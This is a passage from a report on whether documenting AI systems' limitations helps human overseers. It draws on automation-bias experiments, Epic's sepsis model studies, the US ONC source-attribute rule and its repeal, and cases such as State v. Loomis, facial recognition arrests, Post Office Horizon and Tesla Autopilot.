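Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would help clinicians notice that a model was systematically biased. They asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Some predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in very old patients. The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, so clinicians could have seen that it was relying on something irrelevant. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The biased predictions reduced this by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, but the difference between the two reductions was not significant.

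An older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) is closer to documenting limitations. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students who had heard the explanation trusted the aid and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

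A provider could produce this effect unintentionally. The statement "The tool occasionally misreads irregular income because most training claims came from employees" sounds candid and competent, and a caseworker may feel reassured without learning what to check.

### General warnings and expressed uncertainty

Many AI products carry a disclaimer that the output may be wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in images with advice from a language model. The researchers tested a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting of the words the model was least certain about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each measure reduced over-reliance in at least some settings but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which suggests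 that people also rejected more good advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on the model.

Disclaimers may have little effect. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short advisory texts on finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer in small print, in bold or in a banner. Placement did not significantly affect how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. One participant said the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

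This is weak evidence because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for those who saw the bold version, so the question evidently measured something else as well. The study also asked about trust without testing whether people could find errors.

Broader instruction on AI's limitations is harder to assess. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes an exercise in which 185 medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Their accuracy improved, but since they had all attended the lecture, the improvement may be due entirely to the chatbot.

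In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. The trained doctors who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output 15 years later fit this conclusion. But training may still reduce the bias, even if it cannot prevent it. Manzey's laboratory had already shown that training could greatly reduce one kind of error, as long as people encountered that error during the training.

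The review gives providers reason to doubt that a paragraph about automation bias will meet the AI Act's requirement on awareness of it. Most of the students in the spacecraft experiment who had only a warning and an instruction to cross-check still missed the first unreported fault.

### Why some information helps

Information has improved people's handling of wrong outputs mainly when they could recognise a doubtful case and do better than the system once they looked. Both conditions held in the woodpecker experiment and, after the lessons, in the traffic-light experiment. People judging fake reviews could recognise doubtful cases but had no better answer. People answering multiple-choice questions were much weaker than GPT-3.5, so advice on when to ignore it could help them little. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee improvement, as shown by the students who checked every reading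 and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

An instruction to compare the joiner's deposits with his invoices meets both conditions, but a bare warning about self-employed claimants meets only the first. None of these experiments compared such an instruction with such a warning among caseworkers, but the difference resembles the one between the woodpecker and review cases.

General disclaimers and repeated exposure to errors tend to make people rely less on all outputs, including correct ones. Reliance on all outputs tends to rise when people are given a high accuracy figure, a fluent explanation or a reason for past errors. The increase improves results if people have relied too little on a good system, as the participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had. It does harm when the system is poor, or when the overseer's main task is to catch its rare mistakes.

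Two later experiments by Yin and colleagues, and another by Rechkemmer and Yin, confirmed that stated accuracy affects how people use a model. The finding that reasons can increase trust in wrong outputs dates back to 2003 and has reappeared with language models, though the results from radiologists show that this depends on the format and the reader. There is less evidence that describing specific failures helps. It comes largely from one group of woodpecker images and one traffic light task, both with crowd workers. A second task in each of those studies showed no benefit.

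### From the laboratory to the manual

Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour, and their participants had little expertise in the task and little at stake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, criticises unrealistic tasks and participants without relevant skills. It also notes that researchers have paid less attention to people who ignore good advice, and mostly study single encounters in which a person accepts or rejects an output with a known correct answer. By contrast, a caseworker uses the same tool for years, may never learn whether she was right, and can phone the claimant to find out more.

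Professionals' expertise could make documentation more useful to them than the experiments suggest. Crowd workers often failed to benefit from a warning because they couldn't judge the case themselves. Professionals usually have that ability, so they may only need to know where to look. The experiments with doctors don't settle this, since they mostly tested explanations or general training. The pathologists in Cai and colleagues' study received specific advice, but they weren't randomly assigned to receive it.

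Error rates in the laboratory are also far higher than most providers would accept. The AI was wrong in eight of the 15 test questions given to the crowd workers who were taught, in three of the six cases in the study that planted errors for doctors, and in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. Researchers need frequent errors to measure anything in a short session. If a real system is wrong in 2% of cases, someone who reviews 50 cases a day sees about one error a day among 49 correct outputs. Long runs of correct outputs encourage people to stop checking, so a warning that works when every third output is wrong may not work in the clinic.

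The most important difference for documentation is timing. Cabrera and colleagues showed their notices beside the relevant cases, the traffic light lessons came just before the test, and the spacecraft students trained with the aid in the same session as the main trial. None of these experiments tested a paragraph that someone read in a manual months before needing it. They give more support to a specific notice on the screen than to the same sentence in a manual. To test the manual itself, a hospital could give a random half of its new staff the section on known failures, wait three months, and then include past cases with known errors in an ordinary training session.

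## Evidence from AI tools in use in hospitals

US hospitals are one of the better places to study what happens when staff use an AI tool every day for years, which a laboratory experiment can't show. Hundreds of them run the same prediction models inside the same record software, so researchers can compare one model across many sites. Researchers can also compare each score with what later happened to the patient, including patients the model didn't flag. A recent federal rule required the software to make information about a predictive tool's limits available to the staff who use it.

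The evidence is observational, which weakens it. Nobody randomly assigned the tools or their documentation to hospitals, and an alert can change a patient's treatment and therefore the recorded outcome.

### Sepsis alerts at Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose model briefs lacked most of the items on an audit's checklist, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

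*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations, and Michigan's alert threshold was within the range Epic suggested, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. It generated alerts for 18% of all patients, according to Patient Safety Solutions' summary of the study.

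That amounts to about 6,900 hospitalisations with an alert, of which roughly 840 involved sepsis. Staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and about 1,700 others developed sepsis without an alert.

### What the documentation led clinicians to expect

Epic's internal documentation gave the model an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan it was 0.63. Few doctors could say what this difference means for a patient, but the bell curves used earlier for the caseworker give a rough answer, with one curve for the scores of patients with sepsis and another for everyone else's. If *d′* is again the distance between their centres, and Φ converts standard deviations into a share, then

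AUC = Φ(*d′* / √2), and the share of sepsis cases caught = Φ(*d′* − 0.95)

when the model wrongly flags 17% of patients without sepsis, as it did at Michigan.

| | Implied by an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | Measured at Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases with an alert | 52% to 65% | 33% |
| Alerts that are right | 18% to 21% | 12% |
| Risk of sepsis when there is no alert | 3% to 4% | 5% |

For an AUC of 0.63, the formula predicts that 31% of cases are caught. The measured figure is 33%, so the estimate is probably roughly right.

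A clinician who trusted the documentation would therefore have expected the model to catch more than half of all cases. Her mistake would matter most when no alert appeared. About 6.6% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis, and she would have thought that the absence of an alert cut the risk roughly in half, when it cut the risk only to a little over 5%. The model's negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have sepsis, was 95%, compared with 93% for a model that never raised an alert.

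### Why the figures differed

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic's definition used billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis at some point during a hospital stay, but it is a poor guide to whether an alert came in time to help.

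The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards adds little to what she knows. If the documentation had included this, doctors could have given less weight to scores that rose just after they ordered antibiotics.

Michigan's result doesn't hold everywhere. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. The model could therefore perform within Epic's range in some hospitals. The documentation would have been more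 useful if it had also explained which patients and which definition of sepsis the figures came from. A cancer centre could then have seen that the figures might not apply to it.

### The second version

In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, all of which had adjusted it. They compared the sites at whatever threshold caught 60% of the sepsis cases included in the analysis.

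| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% of included cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's own figures were more accurate this time. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and the independent results were about as good or better. The new version also outperformed the old one at all four sites, where the old version's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

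Hospitals still need their own figures. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's included cases. Michigan's threshold of 14 would have given Emory's staff more alerts to deal with. Instructions that recommended a single threshold would therefore be unsuitable for some hospitals.

The last row of the table comes from a limitation that Epic identified. Epic recommends disregarding scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available. A doctor can easily apply this to a single patient, because she can see whether the result is back. But she can't tell from the recommendation how often the problem occurs. At Michigan, 30% of the sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, so they had no reliable score beforehand. If these patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's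 sepsis cases, not 60%. At Emory the figure is 54%.

The meaning of an alert also depends on the period it covers. At these thresholds, staff would need to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours, but only four to eight to find one who develops it at any time during the stay. Wong and colleagues suggest that the longer period may suit decisions such as adding a patient to a watchlist. A nurse who knows only that "20% of alerts are right" might expect sepsis within hours and respond too strongly. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours would considerably reduce the number of alerts but wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

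The results may overstate the model's performance. The study counted sepsis only when staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both. The rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The study also wasn't designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version as of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Some of those still using the old version may have had good local results, or lacked the staff to manage the change. But health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to a 2025 study by Nong and colleagues, cited by Wong and colleagues. A hospital that has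 never tested its tool this way can't know whether a critical study's findings apply to it.

### A rule to show limitations in the software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having it, so ONC's requirements apply to software in almost all of them.

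In January 2024, ONC (2024) published a final rule known as HTI-1, which included new requirements for decision support software. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to supply "source attributes", meaning facts about a tool and where its advice comes from. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists several groups:

- *Origin.* The publication behind the advice, the developer, the source of funding, and the dates of release and revision. Older decision support software already had to provide these.
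- *Personal data.* Whether the tool uses specific demographic data, information on social circumstances or health assessments.
- *Details of the tool.* Its output, its intended use and the uses that are out of scope.
- *Development.* Descriptions of the training and test data.

An out-of-scope entry for the sepsis model might have warned staff not to rely on first-hour scores without a blood count. A description of the test data could have shown that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. The rule did not guarantee that a developer would write either entry well. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the rule also applied only to predictive tools supplied as part of certified software. A hospital might therefore get no similar documentation for a model it bought elsewhere.

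The information had to be in plain language and available to users by "direct display, drill down, or link out", so a developer could comply by putting it behind a link, away from the score. ONC's leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (December 2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their leadership and software developers to "show me the source attributes!", which suggests ONC didn't expect everyone to find the information without help.

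The attributes were intended for organisations as well as clinicians. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* says that they would help organisations judge whether a predictive tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. HTI-1 also included requirements for managing the risks of predictive tools.

### How the rule ended

On 29 December 2025, just under a year after the deadline, the office proposed removing these requirements in a rule called HTI-5. The rule would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, including the one on decision support. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* attributes the decision support changes to a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

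The proposal drew more than 6,400 public comments. The American Hospital Association supported removing duplicate criteria but asked the office to keep the decision support criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected that, without standardised disclosures, they would have to do more AI vetting themselves.

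ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, to take effect on 28 December. It gave way on many points, removing 14 criteria instead of 34, but it did not keep the source attributes. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* lists four parts of the decision support rules that it removed:

- the requirement to support source attributes
- the requirement to let users access and modify them
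- the risk management requirements for predictive tools
- a related duty on developers to maintain the information

The change goes further than repealing the 2024 additions. ASTP/ONC's proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), notes that requirements from 2012 already included showing the source of decision support advice. The final rule removes all source attributes for both predictive models and "evidence-based" tools, such as those that warn about a drug interaction. It keeps a feedback requirement only for the evidence-based tools.

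According to National Law Review, ONC's reason is that developers reported most clinical users did not engage with the information. More generally, ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), says that removing burdensome requirements will give developers more time to support the technological needs of hospitals and doctors. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.5 billion, Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

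ONC also argues that widely adopted functions will remain even without a requirement. This is plausible for a function like family health history, because a developer has little reason to remove a working function that customers use. It is less convincing for source attributes, because someone has to write new entries for each new model and revise them after each update. If developers stop, the screen that displays the attributes may well remain, but it will be empty or out of date.

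Hospitals may also have to pay separately for functions that certification used to require. Commenters warned that developers could sell the removed functions as optional extras, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC replied that customers probably already pay for these functions, and that separate charges would make the cost visible. But in its own analysis, ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings in innovation instead of lowering prices. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health record software, welcomed several of the changes while it was still evaluating the rule.

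### Rarely opened and not useful

The fact that most clinical users did not engage with the information does not by itself show that it was not useful. A regulator can still reasonably consider low use, because money spent on information that hardly anyone reads could be spent on something better.

The first problem is whom to count. Suppose a hospital has 3,000 clinical users and a committee of 12 that approves prediction tools and sets their thresholds. If only the committee reads the source attributes, 0.4% of users have opened them. But if the committee raised a threshold or rejected a model because of what it read, that would affect every patient the tool scores. Counting readers would miss this effect, and counting page views per alert would make it look even smaller.

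A committee could get the information from a document instead of the software. That is a reason to stop requiring access for every clinical user, but ONC could still have required developers to supply the information to the hospital. The final rule removed both requirements.

A low count could also have causes other than a lack of interest. Staff may not have known the information existed, may have had no time to follow a link during a shift, or may have found the entries too vague to help. A nurse who opens a page and finds only an AUC of 0.83 has good reason not to return, and the page should be improved. Even a well-written entry would probably have less effect if staff had to follow a link to it than if it appeared beside the case.

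The usage data came from developers, who had to bear the cost of the requirement. But they are also best placed to record what users open, and they may have reported it accurately. To judge the report, a hospital would want to know how developers counted use, in which jobs people opened the information, and whether use was rising.

The requirement was also new. Developers had to comply by the end of 2024, and the office proposed to abolish it less than a year later. By then, a hospital that reviews its prediction tools once a year might have used the information in only one review.

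None of this shows that source attributes worked. The experiments offer little evidence that a general document improves decisions, which is consistent with the office's point about a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The sepsis model also shows a weakness in any rule that relies on developers' own figures. If Epic had put its original AUC range on the screen in 2019, more clinicians at Michigan might have mistakenly trusted the model.

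Researchers could have tested the requirement with the software itself. For instance, staff on half the wards in a hospital could have seen the most important limitation beside each alert, while staff on the other wards had only the link. The hospital could have compared how often each group dismissed false alarms and how often it missed sepsis. Researchers could have measured the effect on buyers by asking committees which entries had changed a decision.

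### What hospitals have to find out for themselves

The developer knows some limitations, such as the need for an early blood count, and can describe them once for every customer. If it doesn't, each hospital has to discover them separately. Other limitations, such as the share of alerts that are correct, depend on the hospital's own patients, and source attributes could never have supplied those figures for every site. The final rule makes it harder for hospitals to obtain the limitations the developer knows about, and it doesn't help them measure the rest.

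A small hospital will probably have the most trouble finding enough cases to evaluate a model and someone who can do the analysis. If 2% of its 5,000 encounters a year involve sepsis, it sees 100 cases. If a model catches 60 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 50% to 70%, so a year of data gives only a rough estimate of how many cases the model misses.

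Hospitals can still ask for the information in their contracts, but a hospital that wants to know whether a model was tested on patients like its own may now have to negotiate for the answer. The FDA's guidance still recommends disclosure for some clinical software, and laws against discrimination still apply to predictive tools. ONC's 2024 leaflet presented the information as a way to help clinicians comply with the health department's rules against discrimination in decision support tools.

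ONC may address AI oversight again in its next rule, HTI-6, which the health department could propose before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the rule would include new transparency requirements.

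## Cases where warnings were missing or ignored

When hospital staff don't open the page on a tool's limits, it is hard to trace the harm to any one decision. Courts, regulators and journalists can sometimes do so by reconstructing who knew what and when. These cases show how warnings fail, but not how often they fail or work, because hardly anyone investigates when an officer heeds a warning and decides not to make an arrest.

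A warning can fail because nobody writes it, because the writer doesn't pass it on, because the overseer doesn't read it, or because reading it doesn't change her decision.

### State v. Loomis

In early 2013, Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the sentencing judge received a background report with attached scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. All three scores, each on a scale from one to ten, put Loomis at high risk.

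The background report on Loomis included a clear warning that COMPAS scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless argued that the judge should use them to choose the sentence. The judge told Loomis that his COMPAS assessment showed a high risk to the community, and gave the assessment as one of his reasons for ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years under supervision.

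The Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. The judge had said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the court accepted that he had given them little or no weight. That may be true, but people can't easily tell how much a number has influenced them, and he was defending his own decision. Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may consider a score but not rely on it. Green doubts that judges can limit a score's influence as the court intended.

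The court also required background reports with COMPAS scores to list the limits on their use, and said that five cautions should accompany them.

| Caution | What a judge could do with it |
|---|---|
| The developer treats its method as a trade secret, so the court can't see how the tool weighs its factors | Check the listed answers about the defendant's record, but not how the tool used them |
| Scores come from group data and can't identify a particular high-risk person | Look for facts that set the defendant apart from the group, without being told which ones matter |
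| Some studies raise the question of whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk | Very little, because the caution gives no figure |
| The tool uses a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring | Give the score less weight, without knowing how much less |
| The developer designed the tool for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing | Use the score when setting conditions of supervision, and leave it out when choosing the length of a sentence |

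The caution about the tool's original purpose is the most useful, because it separates decisions where the score may help from those where it shouldn't count. But the background report already contained much of the same information, and the judge still cited the score.

The court left more specific material it had available out of the cautions. Its opinion quotes the state's corrections department, which explains that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. A judge could check a file for that pattern in a few minutes. The department also predicts that its staff will disagree with a score in about 10% of cases.

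A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicted that the cautions would have little effect. Judges can't tell from them how serious the criticisms are, so they don't know how far to discount a score. Some states require judges to use such tools, which suggests to them that the tools are reliable. People also tend to shift their later judgments towards a number they saw early. The comment recommended stricter measures, such as excluding tools whose developers keep their methods secret.

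It also cited a finding by the news organisation ProPublica that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, disputes ProPublica's analysis. Even a judge who accepted the figure could hardly lower black defendants' scores to compensate, because defendants have a right not to be sentenced on the basis of race, so the state would have to correct the tool or stop using it.

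Justice Abrahamson, who joined the majority, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked but received few answers, and they had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. She wanted sentencing judges to explain the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, which would at least show whether they had thought about the cautions.

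*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* reports an experiment that tested the cautions directly on 878 lay people in the US with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. The cautions changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also didn't get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Simpler language and a statement of the tool's low accuracy made essentially no difference.

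Judges passing sentence may react differently from lay people deciding on bail, and judges also differ from one another. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that judges varied widely in how they used risk assessments and were divided in their attitudes toward them. The same warning may therefore reach both a judge who ignores the scores and one who trusts them too much.

### Facial recognition as a lead

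Facial recognition software compares a photograph with a database, often of mug shots, and lists people who look similar. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes how police near St. Louis used it after two men beat a security guard on a train platform. A detective uploaded a blurry image of one attacker, whose hood and surgical mask hid part of his face. The software returned several names, including Christopher Gatlin's. Gatlin was a father of four with no apparent connection to the scene.

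Two documents gave the detective reason for caution. The city's policy described the results as "nonscientific" and said officers should not use them as the sole basis for any decision. The program's user manual said the system needed a high-quality image to provide accurate candidates.

Police then showed six photographs to the guard, who had a brain injury and had said he remembered almost nothing. He discarded Gatlin's picture and pointed to another man, then became unsure. After an officer encouraged him to picture the two men in a stocking cap, he chose Gatlin. The detective later said in court that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect. The identification was the only evidence police had when they filed the complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In 2024, a judge excluded the identification and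 prosecutors dropped the charges.

A witness had also chosen Gatlin, so the software was formally not the sole basis for the arrest. But a witness's choice adds little evidence when software has already selected someone who resembles the culprit. Suppose a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect from a line-up 70% of the time. If they pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time, an identification raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 88%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom they would pick 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 54%. A policy that requires corroboration should therefore specify what counts, such as fingerprints or phone location data, and exclude a line-up on its own.

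Better documentation couldn't have given the officers every fact they needed. The software performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University says nobody has independently tested it the way police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list of candidates. A provider could therefore honestly say only that the software's error rate on such images is unknown.

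The Post found that 15 of 23 police departments had arrested people identified by the software, without having independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. Of the 75 departments that reporters identified as using the software, only 40 shared arrest records, and 17 of those gave too little detail to assess, so the result isn't a national rate. The figure also counts departments rather than arrests, so it doesn't show how often officers in those departments followed the policy.

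Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches. A trained image examiner had picked him from hundreds of possible matches returned by facial recognition software, so expert review did not prevent the mistake. In a settlement announced in June 2024, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed to require independent evidence before officers seek an arrest warrant for someone the software has identified.

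A case from the following month shows why a rule about evidence can protect people better than a warning about accuracy. Police in Miami arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, and he spent three days in custody. The software had correctly identified him as the man in the video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau had cashed a legitimate $1,500 cheque at the same branch that day. Checking the time stamp of his transaction would have revealed the mistake, which even thorough documentation of the software's error rate would not have done.

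Courts and defendants may not learn that police used the software, in which case defence lawyers can't cite its limits. The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified", though his lawyer found the software mentioned in a police report. An earlier Post investigation, summarised in Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*, found that authorities routinely failed to inform defendants.

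Officers can use the software well if they treat its results as leads. Police credit it with helping to identify people who attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Washington Post notes that federal investigators in those cases also collected phone location data and social media posts.

### Post Office Horizon

Horizon, the accounting system the UK Post Office installed in its branches between 1999 and early 2002, is conventional software rather than AI, but the people it harmed faced a similar problem. According to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) report, some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that the system could produce errors.

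The version of Horizon that replaced the original in 2010 sometimes showed illusory gains and losses. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, is satisfied that a number of employees at both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this. He also found that Post Office staff knew, or should have known, about the first version's errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction" that the data was accurate.

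A loss that never happened can look the same as theft in the accounts. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people faced prosecution and only 50 to 60 of them avoided conviction. Thousands more lost their contracts or faced wrongful suspension.

Even a general warning could have helped here, unlike in Loomis's case. If a prosecution depends on an accounting figure, a statement that the system sometimes shows false losses gives the defence a reason to demand the transaction records and the court a reason to doubt the figure. The court can ask whether the fault could explain this loss without knowing how common the fault is.

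The Post Office both used the system and brought private prosecutions, so admitting the system's errors would have weakened its own cases. A provider that reports a limitation only to the deployer can't assume the deployer will tell the people affected. When the deployer is also the prosecutor, courts and defendants need their own access to the records of known errors.

Volume 1 concentrates on the harm to victims and their compensation, and Williams has left the supporting evidence on who knew what to a later volume. He found that people in both organisations knew about the errors, but Volume 1 doesn't trace each decision not to pass that knowledge on. Those decisions affect the remedy, because a prosecutor who never received an error record needs a different procedure from one who received it and withheld it.

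Parliament has since passed legislation to exonerate those convicted, according to Southern Riverina News' *Suffering of UK Post office scandal laid bare in report*. According to the Post Office's *Horizon & Inquiry*, the Post Office has brought no private prosecutions since 2015, and over £1.2 billion in compensation had been paid to 9,100 people by October 2025. These changes compensate victims and remove one prosecutor, but they don't tell branch managers which errors to look for. In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction*, Williams writes that he first assumed the version of Horizon in use since 2017 was more robust, but that this may not be entirely right.

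### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The owner's manual states limits on its use. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, examined whether the car's design kept drivers attentive enough to supervise Autopilot.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. The regulator set aside 489, for instance because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

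- In 211, the front of the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. Tesla's own recommendations excluded the use of Autopilot in low traction, so the company had stated this limitation.
- In 111, the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering before the car left the road.

Many drivers had enough time to act. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of them, an engaged driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact. At 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour), a car covers 150 metres in five seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard on a dry road needs about 110 metres to stop, so a driver who looks up two seconds before impact, with only 60 metres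 left, cannot stop in time.

In 82% of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. Yet drivers had met Tesla's criteria for monitoring their engagement. A driver can hold the wheel as instructed without watching the road. *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*, published in The Drive, describes earlier findings that include 11 crashes in which drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last seconds.

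Autopilot's design and name also worked against the instructions. The system resisted manual steering and switched off its steering assistance if the driver persisted, which could discourage drivers from staying involved. Other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed their assistance. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver isn't in control, whereas competitors generally use words such as "assist".

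Some drivers crashed after unintentionally overriding the automatic steering. They had turned the wheel enough to cancel it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened within five seconds of the override. Instructions for overriding a system should list which functions stay on, and the driver also needs an immediate signal, because five seconds is too short to work out what is still on.

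In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot, about two million cars. The company acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and it designed the remedy to make driver warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions were on. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the remedy worked.

The regulator's findings are good evidence that many of these crashes were avoidable, but they don't establish how much Autopilot changed the risk of a crash. NHTSA says that gaps in Tesla's data leave the crash rate uncertain. Tesla receives crash data mainly when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. The investigation also leaves out drivers who heeded the warnings and braked in time, so its findings can't be used to estimate how often the warnings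 worked.

### Where the information failed

The four cases differ in where the information failed, and some failed at more than one point.

| Point of failure | Where it happened | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Never written | COMPAS's accuracy in Wisconsin; facial recognition's error rate on poor images | Testing, because no one had the figures |
| Not passed on | Horizon's errors; police use of facial recognition | Disclosure to defendants and courts |
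| Not read | Possibly the St. Louis policy and manual, and Tesla's limits on use | A check or message when someone uses the system |
| Read without effect | The original warning in Loomis's background report | A rule that another person enforces, or removal of the score |

The entry on unread warnings is uncertain because the investigations don't establish which officers or drivers had read the documents. Even in Loomis's case, the evidence is indirect. The Supreme Court inferred from the background report, which included the score's limits, that the judge was aware of them.

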